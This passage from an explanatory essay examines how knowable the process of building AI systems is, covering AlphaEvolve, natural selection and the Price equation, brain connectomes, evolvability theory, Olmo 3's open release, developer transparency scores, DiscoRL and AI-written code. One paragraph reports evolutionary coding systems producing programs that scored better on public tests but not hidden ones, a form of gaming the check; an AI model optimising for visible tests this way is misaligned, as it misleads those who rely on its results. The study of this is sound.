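In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model proposes the mutations (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. The starting program can be very crude. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database and puts it in a prompt, together with other earlier programs and their scores. One of Google's Gemini models replies with an edit to the code. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program, scores it and adds it to the database.

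An earlier Google DeepMind system, FunSearch, needed millions of suggestions from small language models to evolve 10 to 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of suggestions. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. It also led to a way of multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires.

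According to Google DeepMind (2025), a gradient-based search program, changed by 15 mutations, produced the multiplication method. A programmer can read the search program, which is ordinary code. The method is a set of numbers that the program found. Anyone can check it with algebra, but the search produced no explanation of why 48 multiplications are enough.

Other groups soon built open versions, and one of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. More recent work also proves that the programs it finds are correct. Sergey Shirobokov, who also worked on AlphaEvolve, co-wrote a November 2026 post, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026). Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reports that teams of Gemini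 4 agents developed the algorithms and proved them correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. As with Hillis's sorters, such a proof shows that a program works, whether or not it helps anyone understand how.

Because these systems produce code, researchers can study how their products evolved by classifying each edit, which would probably be much harder for a flipped bit in Thompson's string. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of four such systems and used a language model to sort every edit into nine types, such as fixing a bug, tuning a constant or changing the algorithm's structure. People who labelled 200 of the edits without seeing the model's answers chose exactly the same labels as the model 74.5 percent of the time.

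The detailed findings make evolution look less effective than the headline results do. Tuning constants was the most common type of edit, though structural changes were more likely to raise the score. About 30 percent of the lines added in a typical run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues also took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their constants, using a standard method and 24 trials each. In 13 cases, the tuned program scored at least as well as the best program from the entire run. On programming-contest problems, two of the four systems often produced programs that did better on the public tests but not on the hidden ones, a milder version of the problem with GenProg's empty list. People also still find it hard to define a good score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many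 months discovering constraints they had not known they needed to specify.

The programming language can't be the whole explanation for the readability. Hillis could read every instruction in his sorters without understanding how they worked. John Koza, who pioneered the evolution of whole programs around the same time, bred them in an ordinary programming language by swapping pieces at random, and found that the successful ones were a mess. Selection in all these systems rewards whatever scores well, and an untidy program can score as well as a tidy one. The main difference seems to be where the variations come from. Random changes aren't guided by how a person would divide up a problem. A language model has trained on code that people wrote for other people, so its edits tend to use named functions and familiar techniques. AlphaEvolve's users can also make readability part of the score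 by having a language model grade each program's simplicity.

However, AlphaEvolve's building process is harder to describe than Thompson's. Thompson could describe his genetic algorithm in a few paragraphs, but AlphaEvolve's process includes a large language model, with all its weights and everything that went into training them. Nobody can say in detail why the model proposed one edit and not another. Pelleriti and colleagues went back to 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and, for each one, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The replies were nearly always working programs, but almost never the same program. Their median score was 76 percent of the original.

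## How natural selection builds brains

Natural selection is the only mechanism on Penrose's list that has already produced mathematicians. Biologists can state the procedure in a few lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes biologist Richard Lewontin's 1978 version: individuals of a species differ from one another, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others, and some variants leave more offspring than others. In one of Darwin's examples, wolves with longer legs catch more prey, so they are less likely to starve and more likely to have young, which tend to have long legs too. Darwin argued that many rounds of this could turn a patch of light-sensitive tissue into an eye. However, a population can meet all three conditions without changing if selection is already holding several variants in balance.

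In nature, an animal's fitness is roughly how many offspring it leaves, which depends on food, disease, predators and rivals rather than on a fitness function that someone wrote. The process that built the animal's brain therefore includes the surroundings of all its ancestors, which nobody recorded.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Sort the parents into types. Let $q_i$ be the share of parents that belong to type $i$, and $z_i$ their value for some trait, such as leg length. Let $q_i'$ be the share of the offspring that come from those parents, and $z_i'$ the average trait of those offspring. The change in the population's average is then

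$$\Delta\bar{z} = \sum q_i'z_i' - \sum q_iz_i = \sum (q_i'-q_i)\,z_i + \sum q_i'\,(z_i'-z_i)$$

The first sum on the right is the effect of selection, since it depends on some parents contributing more offspring than others. The second covers anything that makes offspring differ from their parents, such as mutation or a poorer diet. Take a population with two types of wolf, and pretend for simplicity that each pup has one parent:

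| Parent's leg length | Share of parents | Pups per parent | Pups' average leg length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cm | 1/2 | 1 | 70 cm |
| 80 cm | 1/2 | 3 | 78 cm |

Three-quarters of the pups come from long-legged parents, so selection contributes $-\tfrac14 \times 70 + \tfrac14 \times 80 = 2.5$ cm. The long-legged parents' pups have legs 2 cm shorter than their parents', which subtracts $\tfrac34 \times 2 = 1.5$ cm. Average leg length therefore rises by 1 cm, from 75 to 76 cm.

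Biologists usually write the same equation in terms of $w$, the number of offspring per parent:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \text{Cov}(w,z) + \text{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The covariance, $\text{Cov}(w,z)$, measures how much the trait and the number of offspring rise together, and $\text{E}$ stands for the average over all parents. For the wolves, the equation is 2 × 1 = 5 − 3. It also applies to programs. In the genetic algorithm worked by hand above, the covariance accounts for the 1s that selection added, and the last term accounts for the 1 that came from mutation.

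The equation holds for every population because it is only algebra, and critics have dismissed it as a tautology, a word Frank had already used for it himself. He values it for separating selection cleanly from everything else, but it can't forecast evolution on its own. To predict the wolves' leg length ten generations from now, someone would need to know how many pups each type will raise in each of those generations, which the equation doesn't provide.

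### From genome to wiring

Natural selection changes how common different genomes are. It cannot adjust a single synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another, the way backpropagation adjusts a single weight. A genome guides the growth of a brain, and the animal's experience then alters the connections. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) describes this as two nested loops, with evolution as the outer loop and learning within one lifetime as the inner loop.

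Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the outer loop. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Often the two loops work together. The first time young rats explore outside the nest, cells in their brains begin to respond to particular places, forming a map. The tendency to form this map is innate, but its contents depend on where the rat has been.

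The human genome is far too small to list a brain's connections. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons and at least $10^{14}$ synapses. Picking out one target among $10^{11}$ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

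That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. It doesn't affect every animal. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a table recording whether each pair is connected would take about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million.

A genome too small to list every connection in a brain can instead encode rules for making them. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size. Rules can also refer to the molecules on neurons' surfaces that help growing nerve fibres find their targets. *Constructive connectomics* concludes that the calculation overestimates the information a brain needs, because it treats every possible pattern of connections as equally available when growth can produce only some of them. The calculation does show that the genome doesn't list the connections, but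 it doesn't show how much of an adult brain's wiring comes from compact rules, from learning or from accidents of growth.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether compact rules can produce a network that works from the start. They gave each neuron in an artificial network a binary label, standing for the molecules on its surface. A much smaller network, the "genome", took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on handwritten digits, trained the genome to imitate the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from the genome, and repeated the cycle. Eventually, a genome of about 2,000 numbers could generate about 600,000 weights, and the large network recognised 94 percent of new digits with no further training. A network of the same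 size reached 98 percent with ordinary training.

The compression was 322-fold, far short of 600,000-fold, and both loops used gradient descent instead of selection. Shuvaev and colleagues had also hoped that compressing the wiring into a small genome would preserve its most general features. Wiring compressed from a network trained on digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. But when they compressed a network that recognised photographs of objects, its first two layers sped up learning to read house numbers.

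Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the rules by which brains develop and learn are much easier to understand than the wiring those rules produce, as with artificial networks. The size of the genome gives some reason to think so, since it limits how complicated the inherited rules can be. But at 6 billion bits, the genome is still far longer than 100 lines of code, and biologists who have the whole sequence can't yet predict from it how a brain will grow.

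### Maps of the worm and the fly

A *connectome* is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and all the synapses between them. The first, for the worm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) reports that it took a decade of tracing neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images. The worm has about 7,000 synapses. The map of an adult fruit fly's brain, completed in 2024 with the help of AI, has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

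These maps are less complete than a trained network's weights. They show where the synapses are, but not how strongly each one acts or, in many cases, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. They also leave out chemical signals that spread between cells without passing through a synapse. Researchers who want to run a connectome therefore have to fill in the missing values first, whereas they can run a language model directly from its weights.

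Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how accurate such a simulation of the worm is. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light, switched on one neuron at a time in 113 animals and recorded how the others reacted. This gave them results for 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment, using the number of synapses as the strength of each connection and gene activity to guess which connections were inhibitory.

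Pairs with large simulated responses tended to have larger real ones. Across all the pairs, though, the simulation's predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. Randi and colleagues then fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements, without adding any connections to the map. The fit improved but was still poor. It was somewhat better for mutant worms that lack one of the main ways of sending signals outside synapses, so part of the mismatch came from signals that the map doesn't show.

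A more recent paper, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, models only the neurons that control the worm's crawling. Without input, the simulated neurons settled into a state that favoured moving forwards, a bias other researchers had also found.

Simulations of the fly have done better, at least on narrower questions. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons with a very simple model. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. This voltage gradually leaks away, but a neuron fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. The effect of a single synapse was the only number in the model that the researchers were free to choose.

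Shiu and colleagues used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The model picked out 11 types, and 10 of them caused the movement when experimenters switched them on in real flies. Four of the other 95 also caused it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, whereas predicting "no movement" for every type would have been right about 92. Its results also depended on the details of the map. Simulated sugar reliably activated the feeding movement with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 simulations after the researchers shuffled them.

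The model's mistakes also help show what it leaves out. In real flies, Phantom neurons trigger feeding, probably by silencing another neuron that holds the movement back. In the simulation every neuron is quiet until something excites it, so there was nothing for Phantom to silence. Another type of neuron, Usnea, seems to rely on a slower kind of chemical signal that the model doesn't include.

The fly's results can't be compared directly with the worm's. Shiu and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about one movement, while Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in every pair of neurons they had measured.

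Kyllmann and Keesey also report a successful prediction about an untested neuron. A simulation of the male fly's nerve cord, which controls the legs, suggested that a neuron called DNb08 drives a rhythm. When experimenters activated it, the fly's legs moved rhythmically, in a pattern different from walking. In another project, researchers took the connections of the fly's visual system from the map and trained the remaining values on a visual task, much as engineers train an artificial network. The trained model predicted new motion-sensitive neurons. Kyllmann and Keesey take the need for training as clear evidence that a map limits what a brain can do but does not determine what it does.

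Even an accurate simulation of a brain doesn't explain how the brain works until researchers test its parts. A strong simulated taste of sugar made 455 neurons fire. Shiu and colleagues switched on and silenced the 200 most active ones one by one, much as Thompson had frozen the cells of his circuit. They found 47 that could each set off the feeding movement alone, 14 of which were also necessary for a normal response. This is progress in understanding, but it concerns a reflex in a brain with about a millionth as many neurons as a human one.

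### Could selection have produced a mathematician's algorithm?

Penrose doubts that natural selection could have produced an algorithm, which he calls T, that generates exactly the P-sentences human mathematicians could in principle see to be true. A *P-sentence* states that some specified computation never halts, for example that a program searching for two even numbers with an odd sum will run for ever. T would have to be extremely sophisticated because, as Penrose points out, mathematicians can establish P-sentences that can't be proved from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation for nearly all of mathematics.

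Questions like these had no bearing on whether our remote ancestors survived. Penrose therefore finds it "extremely hard to see" how selection could have produced T, although he does not call it impossible. He holds that selection instead favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand. For this reason he rejected the charge, which he read in Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), that he denied human abilities had evolved.

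Dennett is a leading defender of the opposite view, that selection built a mind out of nothing but algorithms. On this view, T was never a target of selection. Ancestors would have hunted and bargained better if they could follow a rule, keep an intermediate result in mind, imagine what would happen if something were different and notice a contradiction. The same abilities are useful in a proof, and none of them obviously requires more than computation. Given enough paper and time, someone who can reliably follow written instructions can carry out any computation, including ones that no ancestor had any use for.

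The genome would not have to contain T either. Mathematicians study for years, mostly from the work of earlier mathematicians, and a brain could acquire much of its mathematical skill that way. Language models also learn their mathematics from data, but they are an imperfect parallel for what selection did, because the environment in which human brains evolved contained no set theory.

The age of abstract thought fits this reply. Zador quotes Moravec's guess that it is less than 100,000 years old, which would leave evolution little time to build a mathematical faculty from scratch. Zador adds that there is no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle that a mouse's lacks. But the recent origin of abstract thought fits Penrose's view equally well, since he also thinks that mathematicians rely on a general ability that evolved for other reasons.

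The absence of selection for advanced mathematics counts against an algorithm that evolved specially for mathematics, but neither side's view requires such an algorithm. The two sides disagree about whether a general ability can be computational. Penrose says it cannot, because his argument from Gödel's theorem would apply to a simple computational ability. Without that argument, his point about our ancestors gives no reason to prefer a non-computational ability to a computational one.

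Penrose still has to explain the ability he has in mind. By the logic of the Price equation, natural selection could have built it only if ancestors differed in how much of it they had, passed those differences on, and had more children if they had more of it. He suggested that it might depend on quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, but conceded in 1996 that he and his colleagues lacked direct evidence for the activity they had proposed there. His own objection also applies to his proposal. If no ancestor's life depended on P-sentences beyond the standard axioms, it is unclear why a non-computational ability should be reliable about them either.

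Dennett's side still needs to explain which general abilities evolved and why they remain reliable so far from everyday problems. For now, "general reasoning" is mostly a placeholder for that explanation. Generality doesn't come automatically. In the experiments with compressed wiring, a network that was good at recognizing digits had no advantage in recognizing clothes.

### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

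The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked a more precise question in 2009: which behaviours can evolution reach in a reasonable time? *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) sets out the definitions. An organism's behaviour is a function $r$ that answers +1 or −1 in each situation $x$, for instance to flee or to stay. There is also an ideal function $f$, which gives the best answer in every situation, and a probability distribution $D$ over the situations that the organism meets. Fitness is the average agreement between the two:

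$$\text{Perf}(r) = \text{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,f(x)\,r(x)\,]$$

A perfect organism scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. In each generation, a randomised algorithm proposes mutations of $r$, and each mutant is tested on a limited sample of situations. Selection picks a mutant that does measurably better or, if there is none, one that does about as well. A class of ideal functions is *evolvable* if some scheme of this kind gets close to a perfect score for every function in the class. The number of generations, mutants and tests must grow no faster than a polynomial as the problem gets larger or the required accuracy gets higher.

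Evolution in this sense is equivalent to a restricted form of learning. An ordinary learner sees individual examples with the right answers. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, describes a weaker kind that gets only estimates of statistics about the examples. The weakest kind gets only estimates of how well the target agrees, on average, with functions the learner chooses. Feldman had proved in 2008 that a class of functions is evolvable exactly when this weakest kind of learner can learn it efficiently. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states both directions of the theorem. It follows that anything evolvable can be learned from ordinary examples, as *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) also shows.

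The reverse is false, as parity functions show. Suppose a situation is a string of bits, all strings are equally likely, and the right answer depends on whether a certain group of the bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. An organism that uses the right group except for one missing bit will agree with the ideal on exactly half of all strings, so it scores 0, the same as an organism that has the group completely wrong. Selection therefore has no differences in score to act on until an organism has the group exactly right. A learner that sees individual examples, however, can find the group by solving a set of simple equations.

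Feldman showed in 2010 that if fitness depends on the squared error of a graded response, many more classes are evolvable by schemes in which performance never drops. Feldman concluded that evolvability is more versatile than earlier results had suggested.

The theory leaves out much of biology. It keeps the ideal function and the distribution of situations fixed, although real environments change, partly because of the organisms in them. Mutations act directly on behaviour, without a genome or a period of development in between. The theory also can't settle the disagreement between Penrose and Dennett. Valiant defined mutation as an algorithm, which excludes non-computational ingredients. And high fitness requires good answers only in the situations that $D$ makes likely, so if those are the situations our ancestors faced, an organism could have a perfect score and still be very bad at set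 theory.

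## How much of the building process is known in practice

Nobody recorded the environment in which human brains evolved. Engineers who train a neural network can record almost everything that goes into it, but only some of them publish the record, so outsiders may know less than the engineers about how a network was built.

### A recipe that anyone can download

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, has published nearly everything that went into Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues call this record the "model flow". Outsiders can download:

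| Part of the process | What is public |
|---|---|
| Data | The exact mixture for each stage, and the larger pools it came from: 9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 2 trillion for midtraining and 640 billion for long-context training |
| Samples | 150 billion tokens of pretraining data and 10 billion of midtraining data, for people with less computing power |
| Code | Programs for processing the data, removing duplicates, training at every stage and testing the results |
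| Weights | The model at the end of each stage, and checkpoints (copies of the weights from partway through) |
| Logs | Measurements from the training runs |

An earlier model in the series came with more than 500 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 updates. According to *OLMo* (2024), the model's makers also released tools that show which data it trained on at each step. If a researcher finds that the model learned something between two checkpoints, they can look up the text it trained on during that time.

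Ettinger and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without such a record. Most research on reinforcement learning for language models starts from *open-weight* models, whose makers publish the weights but not the training data. If that data contained the test questions, rewarding the model for arbitrary answers might raise its score as much as rewarding it for correct ones, and researchers who didn't know about the overlap could draw the wrong conclusion about what the rewards had taught it. To avoid this, Ettinger and colleagues trained another version of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, using prompts they had checked against the earlier training data.

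Even this record has gaps. The 56 days of training covered only the final recipe, not the research that led to it. A log can include the learning rate the team used but omit why they expected it to work.

Nobody has read all the data. Reading the pretraining text without a break would take more than 30,000 years, at 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token. People can search it, count things in it and read samples, and Ettinger and colleagues say that the release lets researchers trace the model's reasoning back to its training data. But finding a passage that matches an answer doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer. Testing that directly would mean training the model again without the passage, and a full run costs millions of dollars.

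### What commercial developers disclose

Most people use AI models with far fewer public records of how they were built. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and how people use them. The latest edition came out in December 2025. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models it covered, including Anthropic's Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores reflect what companies disclosed a year ago. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the index's researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI.

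In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), as in the 2023 and 2024 editions, companies disclosed least about training data. They also disclosed little about computing power. On that topic, IBM and Writer, which both sell to businesses, scored 100 percent, and the Chinese company DeepSeek came third with 44 percent. DeepSeek disclosed how long its final training run took, what hardware it used, who provided the hardware and how it divided its computing power internally. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation their final runs used. The only fact about computing that more than half of the companies disclosed was the name of their provider.

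xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 points each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that they share no information about their training data. How much a company discloses seems to depend a great deal on the kind of customer it has. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four developers that sell only to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others on the part of the index that covers how companies build their models. With so few companies, though, one or two unusually open ones could account for much of that gap.

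A low score means that a company hasn't published some information, though its own staff may know it. IBM and Writer show that a company can publish how much computation it used and stay in business. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company prioritises it, rather than on pressures across the industry.

### When the update rule is itself a network

Publishing everything would not guarantee that people understood the procedure, because a machine may have found part of it. People wrote the rule that changes the weights in most networks, but there are exceptions. In 2020, Google's AutoML-Zero project evolved entire learning programs from basic mathematical operations, including some small neural networks trained by backpropagation. Lion, a 2023 alternative to the AdamW optimizer, also came from a search over programs.

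A machine found Lion's rule, and after its discoverers simplified it, the rule was short enough to explain in a sentence. It keeps a running average of each weight's recent slopes, moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of that average, and also shrinks the weights slightly. A person can apply it by hand. In the two-weight network worked through earlier, Lion's first step would raise both weights by 0.1, to 2.1 and 0.2.

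Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind let a machine find a rule with no such short form. Their system, DiscoRL, learns how to do reinforcement learning. An *agent* here is a network that acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards. Normally, people write an equation that turns the rewards into a loss. They also decide what else the agent should predict to help it learn, such as how much reward an action will eventually bring. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had already tried to learn both parts from data. In DiscoRL, a second neural network, the *meta-network*, defines the loss. Its training works like this:

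1. The program gives the meta-network random weights, so at first it is a random update rule.
2. The program creates a large population of agents, each in its own environment. Each agent produces probabilities for its possible actions, along with some extra predictions that have no assigned meaning.
3. The meta-network takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and produces a loss. The agent updates its weights to reduce that loss.
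4. The program estimates how well the updated agents perform. It then works back through their updates to calculate how a small change to each of the meta-network's weights would have affected that performance. The resulting list of slopes is the *meta-gradient*.
5. The program adjusts the meta-network in the direction that improves performance, and the cycle repeats.

When this is finished, researchers can use the meta-network to train new agents in other environments. If $w$ stands for an agent's weights and $m$ for the meta-network's, the two kinds of update are

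$$w' = w - \eta\,\nabla_w L_m(w) \qquad\qquad m := m + \beta\,\nabla_m J(w')$$

Here $L_m$ is the loss that the meta-network defines, $J$ is the agent's performance, and $\eta$ and $\beta$ are learning rates. The second update has a plus sign because higher performance is better.

A toy case shows how the two fit together. Let an agent have a single weight, which starts at 0, and let its performance be $J(w) = -(w-3)^2$, so that the best value is 3. The learned rule has only one number, $m$, and its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-m)^2$, which pulls the agent's weight towards $m$. Suppose $m$ starts at 1 and $\eta$ is 0.5. The agent's weight moves to 0.5, where its performance is −6.25. Raising $m$ slightly would have raised the new weight by half as much, and the slope of $J$ at 0.5 is 5, so the meta-gradient is

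$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial m} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial w'} \times \frac{\partial w'}{\partial m} = 5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$$

With $\beta = 0.4$, $m$ rises from 1 to 2. A new agent that starts at 0 and follows the improved rule moves to 1 in its first step, where its performance is −4. In DiscoRL, $m$ is the full set of weights of a neural network, and the program has to estimate performance from the agents' play.

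Oh and colleagues trained a rule called Disco57 on a standard set of 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of games. They then added those collections to the training set to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on these benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more weights than those used to discover it, and it improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied.

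The code and Disco103's weights are public, so anyone can inspect both the outer procedure, which people designed, and the rule it produced. Oh and colleagues also made every part of the discovery process deterministic so that they could reproduce a run exactly. But explaining why the rule moved an agent's weight in a particular direction requires interpreting a neural network. Oh and colleagues have begun to do this, and found that some of the extra predictions had come to anticipate large rewards and how undecided the agent would soon be between its possible actions.

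Turing's answer about learning machines still applies, because learning can now change the rule for training agents but not the rule for training the meta-network. Penrose could still call such a process knowable, since a person can write all of it down. Learning opacity increases, however, because researchers can no longer explain an agent's training by pointing to an equation that somebody chose for a reason. None of this applies yet to Olmo 3 and Instella, the language models described above, which both learned by update rules that people wrote.

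### Code that AI writes

However, language models increasingly write the rest of the procedure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put the share at Anthropic at 80 percent in June 2026. By September, Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions, according to an October securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

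Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, reports that AI made 91.3 percent of Google DeepMind's code changes as of September 2026. But only 11.9 percent of the requests to merge new code were fully autonomous, meaning that a person had given instructions fewer than three times. In the other 88.1 percent, people set the direction, corrected the work over several rounds or rewrote important parts themselves. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) likewise found that AI was automating some components of AI research while humans remained involved.

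These percentages count human instructions, not how much of the code anyone read, so the 88 percent shows that people still steer most of the work but not how well they understand the code. Someone can correct an AI four times by looking at test results without ever studying the code, or might give one instruction and then read the result line by line.

AI also makes some of the research decisions. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports one of three measurements that the company published. The 26 percent figure is for August 2026, when people still supervised the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, so what we know about this part of the building process depends partly on the judgement of models that people don't fully understand.

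Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave recent models the harder task of coming up with a new training technique, and compared the results with a technique from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The models' best efforts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. People still seem to come up with most new ideas about how to train these systems, although that test covered only one technique.

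Outsiders can't easily tell how much all this matters. Google's October report found no significant end-to-end speed-up in AI research. Yet in late November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant that AI systems were helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. The two statements may be compatible, since AI could speed up some steps a great deal while other steps still limited the overall pace, but the published evidence doesn't show whether they are.

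Penrose assumed that people would know the procedures for building AI, but a model can now write them. As with AlphaEvolve's programs, the code is still text and is probably much easier to read than a list of weights. But its existence no longer guarantees that any person understood it when it was written.

### Data that AI writes

Language models also generate a growing part of the training data. Some of Olmo 3's fine-tuning answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and its midtraining data included examples of step-by-step reasoning to prepare the network for later stages. The institute could publish this text, but not the data used to train other companies' models.

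Someone can repeat the training without that data, using only the published answers, just as they can train a model on a web page without knowing how its author learned to write. The data matters more to someone who wants to explain the result. If Olmo 3 picked up a strange habit from DeepSeek R1's answers, Olmo 3's public record might show which answers contained the habit, but not why DeepSeek R1 had it. Explaining that would require knowing how DeepSeek R1 was built, which is mostly hidden, and DeepSeek R1 may have learned from the output of earlier models.

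### Knowable, known to someone and public

Outsiders sometimes get a closer look. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

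The public therefore knows less than METR, and METR presumably knows less than Anthropic's staff. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers at both organisations who had access to it remained quite uncertain about what it meant.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. More people would then know about its building process, but the process would not necessarily become public.

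The different parts of a building process can also differ in who knows them:

| System | Procedure | Data or environment | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Public | Public, though nobody has read it all | Mostly repeatable from the code and seed |
| Leading commercial model | Known to the developer's staff, with only parts of it public | Held by the developer and mostly secret | Known only if the developer kept a record |
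| Agent trained by Disco103 | Public, but includes a network that people only partly understand | Depends on who trains it | Depends on who trains it |
| Human brain | Public in outline | Mostly lost | Lost |

In the second row, probably no single employee knows the whole process. One team may understand the data filters and another the reinforcement learning, while the full specification exists only in the company's files.

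For Penrose's purposes, lost records are a more serious problem than secrecy or the amount of data. A company could give its secret files to the robot, and a robot with a computer for a brain could go through 25 terabytes much faster than a person. But nobody can give it a full specification of the process that produced human mathematicians, even if every step was ordinary computation. Penrose can, however, choose how his imaginary robot comes about. If simulated environments and repeatable random numbers are enough to produce a mathematician, the robot's builders could keep a complete record from the start, as Oh and colleagues did on a much smaller scale.

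## What the building process reveals about the finished network

Suppose the builders keep a complete record of the code, the data in the order it was used, the seed and every setting. Someone who has the record but has never examined the finished network can always rerun the training, which takes as much computation as the original run. To learn anything sooner, they need a shortcut, and the known shortcuts for today's networks predict a few averages well but little about particular behaviour.

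### Running the recipe again

If a computer does its arithmetic in a fixed order, the same code, data, data order and seed produce exactly the same weights. Large training runs often break that condition, because many processors each compute part of the gradient and the program may add the parts in whatever order they arrive. The order affects the result because computers round as they add. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds up to 1.01.

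These differences begin in the last digit but can grow. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that even extremely small disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge towards different weights. Disturbances made later in training had rapidly diminishing effects. A rerun on different hardware may therefore produce a different network, even if it performs about as well.

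Engineers can force the additions into a fixed order, which usually slows the computation, and the builders of DiscoRL made their runs exactly repeatable. But an exact rerun only produces another copy of the network, so someone who repeated Olmo 3's 56 days of training exactly would end up with a file they could have downloaded and would know no more about why the model answers as it does.

Reruns are more useful when the researcher changes something. Training once with a document and once without it can show whether a behaviour depends on that document, though not how the network produces the behaviour. If small disturbances can change the result of training, the two runs might differ for reasons unrelated to the document, so the researcher would need several runs with it and several without it. This is easy with a small network but very expensive with a large one.

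### Small differences at the start

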